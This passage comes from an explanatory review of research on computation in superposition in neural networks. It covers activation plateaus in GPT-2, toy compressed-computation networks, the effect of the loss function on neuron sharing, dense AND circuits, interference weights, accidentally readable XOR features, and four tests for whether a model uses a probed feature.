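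Their theory also predicts that a change concentrated in a few features should leave the plateau sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel moved activations towards those of an unrelated text, which should change only a few hundred features, and the output did respond earlier than it did to random changes. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, developed a better comparison. As Lee (2024) explains in a summary, the original method for generating random directions involved subtracting the activation under test. Heimersheim then noted in the first report that this flaw may explain much of the difference.

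The plateaus are weak evidence for error correction, as Hänni and colleagues say. Heimersheim warned that the plateaus may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it never normally produces. A model without superposition could also have plateaus, because good predictions often have to stay the same when the input varies slightly.

*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) compares stable regions, where a model's output barely changes, with regions where the same neurons stay active and the layers act as a linear function. The stable regions appear to be much larger, and differences between them correspond to differences in meaning.

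*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) is harder to reconcile with the theory. It describes experiments on artificial activations made by combining features from a sparse autoencoder. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus around such activations, but the experiments showed none like those around real activations. Either the autoencoder's features differ from the ones the model corrects, or the plateaus have another cause.

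*Activation Plateaus* (2025) traces the effect to the model's feed-forward blocks. Holding the outputs of these blocks fixed removed the plateaus, but doing the same to the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, did not. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations. These results agree with the theory, in which feed-forward neurons remove the noise. They don't show that the noise comes from superposition, because feed-forward blocks could also produce plateaus by learning to ignore irrelevant variation in the input.

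## Judging a trained network: shared neurons, and features that are readable but unused

Designed weights prove that circuits can share neurons, but not that training ever finds such weights. To show that a trained network computes in superposition, a researcher has to show that it computes more output features than it has neurons. If she relies on probes, she also has to show that the network uses the features the probes read. Both are difficult even in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

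### A toy network that seemed to share its neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The neurons have to compute ReLU(x) for every feature x, a task known as compressed computation. One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so if features don't share neurons, the network can handle only 50 of them.

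Ignoring a feature with value x adds no loss when x is negative and a loss of x² when x is positive. This loss averages 1/6 over the values of an active feature, so ignoring half the features gives a squared loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network had a lower loss than this on sparse inputs, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

However, the network also had a fixed random matrix and a residual connection. The matrix wrote the 100 features along 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional vector, which the neurons read from and wrote to. The residual connection carried the same vector past the neurons to the output, where the 100 directions served as probes. The full target was x + ReLU(x), and the residual connection supplied x. Because the directions were random, they overlapped slightly, with a typical inner product of about 0.03, even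 though 1,000 dimensions have room for 100 orthogonal directions. The residual connection therefore delivered each feature plus some interference from the others, and the neurons could reduce the loss by correcting this interference.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this task is exactly equivalent to training the neurons alone to output

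ReLU(x) + Mx

Here x is the list of all 100 feature values, and each entry of the matrix M is the negative of the inner product of two different directions. The term Mx mixes other features into every target, which was not part of the intended task.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network trained with M and then trained further without it immediately returned to the loss of 0.083, so M did more than help training find a good solution. When random matrices replaced M, the loss fell as the typical size of their entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as the entries grew larger.

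A rank argument explains these results. Suppose only one feature is active, with a positive value v. Neurons without biases then produce v times a fixed list of 100 outputs. The lists for all 100 features form a 100 × 100 matrix, which has rank at most 50 because the outputs are computed from only 50 neurons. Without M, this matrix should equal the identity, and no matrix of rank 50 has a smaller squared distance from the identity than one that copies 50 features and drops the rest. On such inputs, 50 neurons therefore can't achieve a loss below 0.083, even if features share neurons. A lower loss suggested that the network was solving a different task.

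With M, the matrix should equal the identity plus M, which makes some combinations of features matter more than others. The network can keep the 50 most important combinations and lose less by dropping the rest. For a symmetric random M and neurons that output zero for negative inputs, a rough calculation puts the lowest possible loss at about 0.063, when a typical entry of M is 0.028. This is close to the optimum Bhagat and colleagues found.

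The weights fit this account, since the directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the space of the 50 most important combinations. Weights calculated from M alone also beat 0.083, but they did not match the trained network, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs without error bars.

Each trained neuron responded to many features, and a combination of neurons produced about 70 per cent of the correct response for each feature. Overlapping weights like these are easy to mistake for computation in superposition.

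### A loss that rewards sharing

The rank argument also shows that training on squared error does little to encourage a network to share neurons on this task. One output that is wrong by 1 has the same total squared error as a hundred outputs that are each wrong by 0.1. With fourth powers, the total is 1 for the single large error and 0.01 for the hundred small ones, so a fourth-power loss strongly favours many small errors.

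In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this after removing the residual connection, which makes M zero. Each of the 100 features was active on 2 per cent of inputs. They measured the error for each feature and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across features divided by the mean. It is 1 if a network has zero error on half the features and the same nonzero error on the rest.

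Training with squared loss gave a coefficient of 0.999. The higher powers tested, from 2.5 to 8, gave coefficients between 0.028 and 0.046, and repeated runs differed by at most 0.003. These networks handled every feature about equally well, although they still had only 50 neurons. A network that ignores half the features had a fourth-power loss 28 times higher than the trained network's.

Sharing still causes interference. The network outputs only about 0.81 of each correct value, which reduces the leakage into the outputs for absent features. At this output level, the earlier lower bound implies that one active feature typically disturbs the other 99 outputs by at least 0.08 of its value. The total squared error on inputs with one positive feature is then at least 38 per cent higher than if the network ignored half the features. The shared solution is better only under a loss that penalises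 large errors heavily. The experiment shows that training can produce shared circuits, but not that it does so in language models, which train on a different loss.

The weights show how the network does it. Each feature connects to between five and seven neurons with large positive weights of about 0.34, and to the rest with slightly negative weights. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, so they read each feature from its own set of neurons.

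To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was the second feature's. They also rebuilt the network from its sets of neurons and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for the others, and the scale of the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. Other sets of neurons worked as well if they overlapped little, so the assignment that training found hardly matters. The gap in loss comes from small variations in the trained weights, which the researchers only partly understand.

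This arrangement resembles the random connections in the designed AND layer, but the tasks differ, since the trained network computes functions of single features. In a larger network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the coefficient of variation was still low, at 0.06, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether that network used the same mechanism.

### What the loss does to the feature directions

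Borobia and colleagues studied the effect of the loss in 400 small networks, leaving some untrained for comparison. Most of the networks had twice as many features as neurons. The researchers treated each feature's input weights as its direction in the layer and calculated how many on/off features could be active at once before linear probes with thresholds failed.

| Neurons | Squared loss | Fourth-power loss | Untrained |
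|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Probes can read every feature in every combination while fewer features are active than the value in the table. After training with squared loss, the worst feature is unreadable once two features are active, or even one in the smallest networks. The directions of neglected features become so short that combinations of other features can easily reproduce them. Even with the best linear probes, average interference in the squared-loss networks was 19 to 32 times the lower bound, whereas the fourth-power networks came within 0.1 per cent of it.

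Most of the readability was already present in the untrained networks, so comparing only the two losses would overstate the fourth-power result. The untrained networks' random directions also came within 2 per cent of the lower bound. Training with the fourth-power loss raised the limit by 42 per cent at 50 neurons but by only 18 per cent at 400. Every network had the same number of training steps, so the largest ones may have needed longer. These limits apply to on/off inputs, whereas the networks trained on continuous values.

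### A dense circuit for AND

The designed layer for computing every pairwise AND connects each neuron to only a few features. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the same task and found a different circuit. The network had 100 on/off input features, three of them active at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons. A second layer of trained weights read the AND of each pair from the neurons' activations. For any given pair, the vast majority of inputs activate neither feature, so Newgas weighted the loss to make the cases with zero, one and two active features count equally.

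Each neuron's input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any two features, the signs of their weights divide the neurons into four groups. The table shows what a neuron in each group outputs if its bias is 0.05 and no other feature is active.

| Active features | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
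|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the averages of the outer two groups, subtracting those of the middle two, and multiplying the result by 4 gives the AND, which is 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. For another pair of features, the same neurons form different groups, so every neuron contributes to every output.

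Other active features add noise, which averaging over neurons reduces. With 1,000 neurons, the sparse design averages over only about 10 for each pair, while the dense circuit averages over all 1,000. Each neuron in the dense circuit is noisier, but Newgas estimates that averaging over more neurons more than compensates when few features are active. The training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every pair its own, training produced the dense circuit.

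The circuit fails when too many features are active. With about ten or more active, training often settled on poorer solutions, such as outputting 0.4 for every active member of a pair.

A researcher who looks for small, separate groups of connections would miss a circuit like this. How much the first layer has learned is also unclear. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights had a similar pattern. Learning two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor.

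### Connections that are by-products

Shared neurons and overlapping directions also make it hard to trace a circuit from its weights. If W is the weight matrix between two layers, the connection from feature j in one to feature i in the next has strength

bᵢ·(Waⱼ)

Researchers call this a virtual weight because the network stores W, not the individual connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses virtual weights that exist only because of superposition.

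For example, suppose a feature "pet food" in the next layer should respond to "cat", and W reads "cat" along its direction, (1, 0). The virtual weight from "cat" to "pet food" is 1. But the direction of "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so "happy" also has a virtual weight of 0.6 to "pet food", which the network doesn't need. Reading along (1, −0.75) would remove that weight in this small layer, but with more features than dimensions, the network can't remove all such weights.

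In a large layer, interference weights can hide real connections. For example, suppose a layer has 40,960 features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and an output feature reads just one of them, with a weight of 1. The other virtual weights are typically about 0.016, but around 56 of them are larger than 0.05 in absolute value. If the output feature also had a useful connection of 0.05, we couldn't distinguish it from those 56 by size alone.

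Olah, Turner and Conerly consider this a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by tracing how the model handles one input, because only the features active on that input matter. But a list of connections for one input doesn't show which connections matter across all inputs.

A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, reports an interference weight in a trained transformer, identified by its effect on the training loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so keeping only the largest would retain some interference weights and discard some real connections.

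The Transformer Circuits Thread note uses two better measures. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much it affects the function the model computes. A large weight can have little effect, for instance if its input feature is almost never active. A weight's helpfulness is the change in the loss when researchers remove only that weight. If the loss falls, the weight was hurting the model's performance on average.

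### Features that are readable by accident

Newgas's frozen layer worked because a random layer already makes pairwise ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues prove this for on/off features in a layer with normally distributed input weights and no biases. For a fixed number of active features, a width of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to keep every reading within ε of the correct value.

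To read the AND of features i and j, the probe looks at each neuron's two weights for them. It gives the neuron a positive weight if the two have the same sign and an equally large negative weight if they have opposite signs. The probe then works as follows:

1. If both features are on, two weights of the same sign reinforce each other, while opposite weights partly cancel. After the ReLU, with input weights of standard deviation 1 and no other active features, neurons with matching signs output 0.80 on average and the others 0.33.
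2. The probe subtracts the second group from the first, and its scale turns the difference into a reading of 1.
3. If only feature i is on, its weight alone determines the neuron's output. The sign of the weight for j is random, so the two groups have the same average and the expected reading is 0.
4. If neither feature is on, the signs of both weights are unrelated to the output, and the expected reading is again 0.

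The error in a particular reading shrinks as the number of neurons grows. With two active features, one of them in the pair, it is typically about 0.14 for 1,000 neurons and 0.04 for 10,000. With more active features, the error grows roughly in proportion to k/√d, where k is the number of active features and d is the number of neurons.

This layer has not been trained to compute an AND, and no later layer needs to use one, so an accurate AND probe is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

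The same reasoning applies to XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. If a layer's activation vector is just the sum of the directions of the features that are on, no linear probe can read their XOR. The probe's readings for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same total as its readings for "first only" and "second only", but a correct XOR probe would need totals of 0 and 2. Applying a threshold to the readings doesn't help, because the two totals would still have to differ.

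Nevertheless, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports that linear probes on language models could read XORs of apparently unrelated features. The models seemed to have no reason to compute these XORs. A model also could not reserve capacity for every XOR, since 100 features have about 10³⁰ XORs if any number of features may be combined.

The model may compute some XORs because they are useful, or they may arise by accident or as a by-product of other computation. A commenter on Marks's post suggested that shared neurons could produce them. If two circuits use the same neuron, its response to one feature depends on whether the other is on, which is enough to make combinations of the two features readable.

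The random layer shows that such by-products are possible. An XOR is a weighted sum of two features and their AND, so if all three are readable from a layer, the XOR is too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains Marks's result. They also advise caution about sparse autoencoders, because some of the recovered features may play no part in the model's computation.

### Four tests, in order

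Suppose a linear probe on one layer of a language model correctly detects texts that are both in French and about a dog. Four tests can help determine whether the model computes and uses this AND. They are ordered from easiest to hardest to carry out, so it makes sense to start with the first.

To compare the trained layer with a random one, the researcher replaces only that layer's weights with random ones of similar size, runs the same texts through the network, and fits a new probe with the same number of examples. Randomising the whole model would also destroy the "French" and "dog" features that earlier layers supply, and that alone would make the trained model look better.

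If the probe on the random layer is equally accurate, the trained layer's probe accuracy is no evidence that training created the AND. The model might still use the AND, since training can make use of something that random weights would also provide. If the trained layer's probe is clearly more accurate, training has made the AND easier to read, but possibly as a side effect of computing something else.

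Testing a probe on combinations of features held out of its training data can reveal that it learned the wrong feature. A probe for "French" fitted only on texts that aren't about dogs could equally well have learned "French XOR dog", because the two are identical on those texts. They always disagree on texts about dogs, so a probe that had learned the XOR would get every one of those texts wrong.

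Fitting procedures may favour the plain feature. In Newgas's example circuit, the combined readout weights for an XOR are about 2.4 times as large as those for a single feature, so a penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to learn the XOR. This effect depends on the circuit and the type of penalty, so it can't replace the test.

A probe that fails on held-out texts hasn't necessarily learned an XOR, because a probe that cancels interference only for the combinations in its training data also fails. A probe that succeeds can read the feature in new contexts. But a probe on a random layer can succeed too, so success isn't evidence that the network uses the feature.

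To test whether later layers respond to a feature, a researcher has to change that feature without changing the others. She does this by adding the feature direction to the activation or subtracting it. Moving the activation along the probe direction instead can change other features too, as in the earlier steering example.

Subtracting the average activation without a feature from the average with it gives a simple estimate of the feature's direction, but the estimate is accurate only if the other features are equally common in both groups of texts. In the two-neuron layer with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (0.6, 0.8), suppose 80 per cent of the cat texts are happy and only 50 per cent of the others. The estimate for "cat" then includes 0.3 times the happy direction and becomes (1.18, 0.24). Matching the two groups on the other features removes this error.

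An AND needs a different comparison, because "French" and "dog" have their own effects on the activations. The researcher averages the activations over matched texts of all four kinds and calculates

D = h(both) − h(French only) − h(dog only) + h(neither)

If the layer adds the two feature directions, D is zero. Otherwise, D is the part of the average activation that appears only when the two features occur together. Subtracting D from the activations for a French text about a dog removes that part and leaves both separate features. D can be nonzero even in a random layer, so a nonzero D alone doesn't show that the model uses the AND.

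To test whether later layers use the AND, the researcher predicts a specific effect of subtracting D, such as a lower probability for words that suit only French texts about dogs. She then compares subtracting D with subtracting a random vector of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction alters the output. If only subtracting D has the predicted effect, later layers depend on the AND, at least on texts of this kind.

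If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the AND, or the change may have been so small that later layers corrected it, as the plateaus in GPT-2 suggest they could. The model may also have the same information in another layer or at another word, or use the AND only for predictions the researcher didn't measure. She can rule out some of these explanations by repeating the test with a larger change or at several positions at once.

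Passing all four tests is good evidence that the model uses one particular AND. It doesn't show that the circuit shares neurons, because a neuron devoted to this AND would produce the same results. A layer computes in superposition only if it computes more features like this one than it has neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could check all 100 outputs of a 50-neuron network, but meeting the same standard for a layer of 10,000 neurons would require evidence for more than 10,000 computed features.
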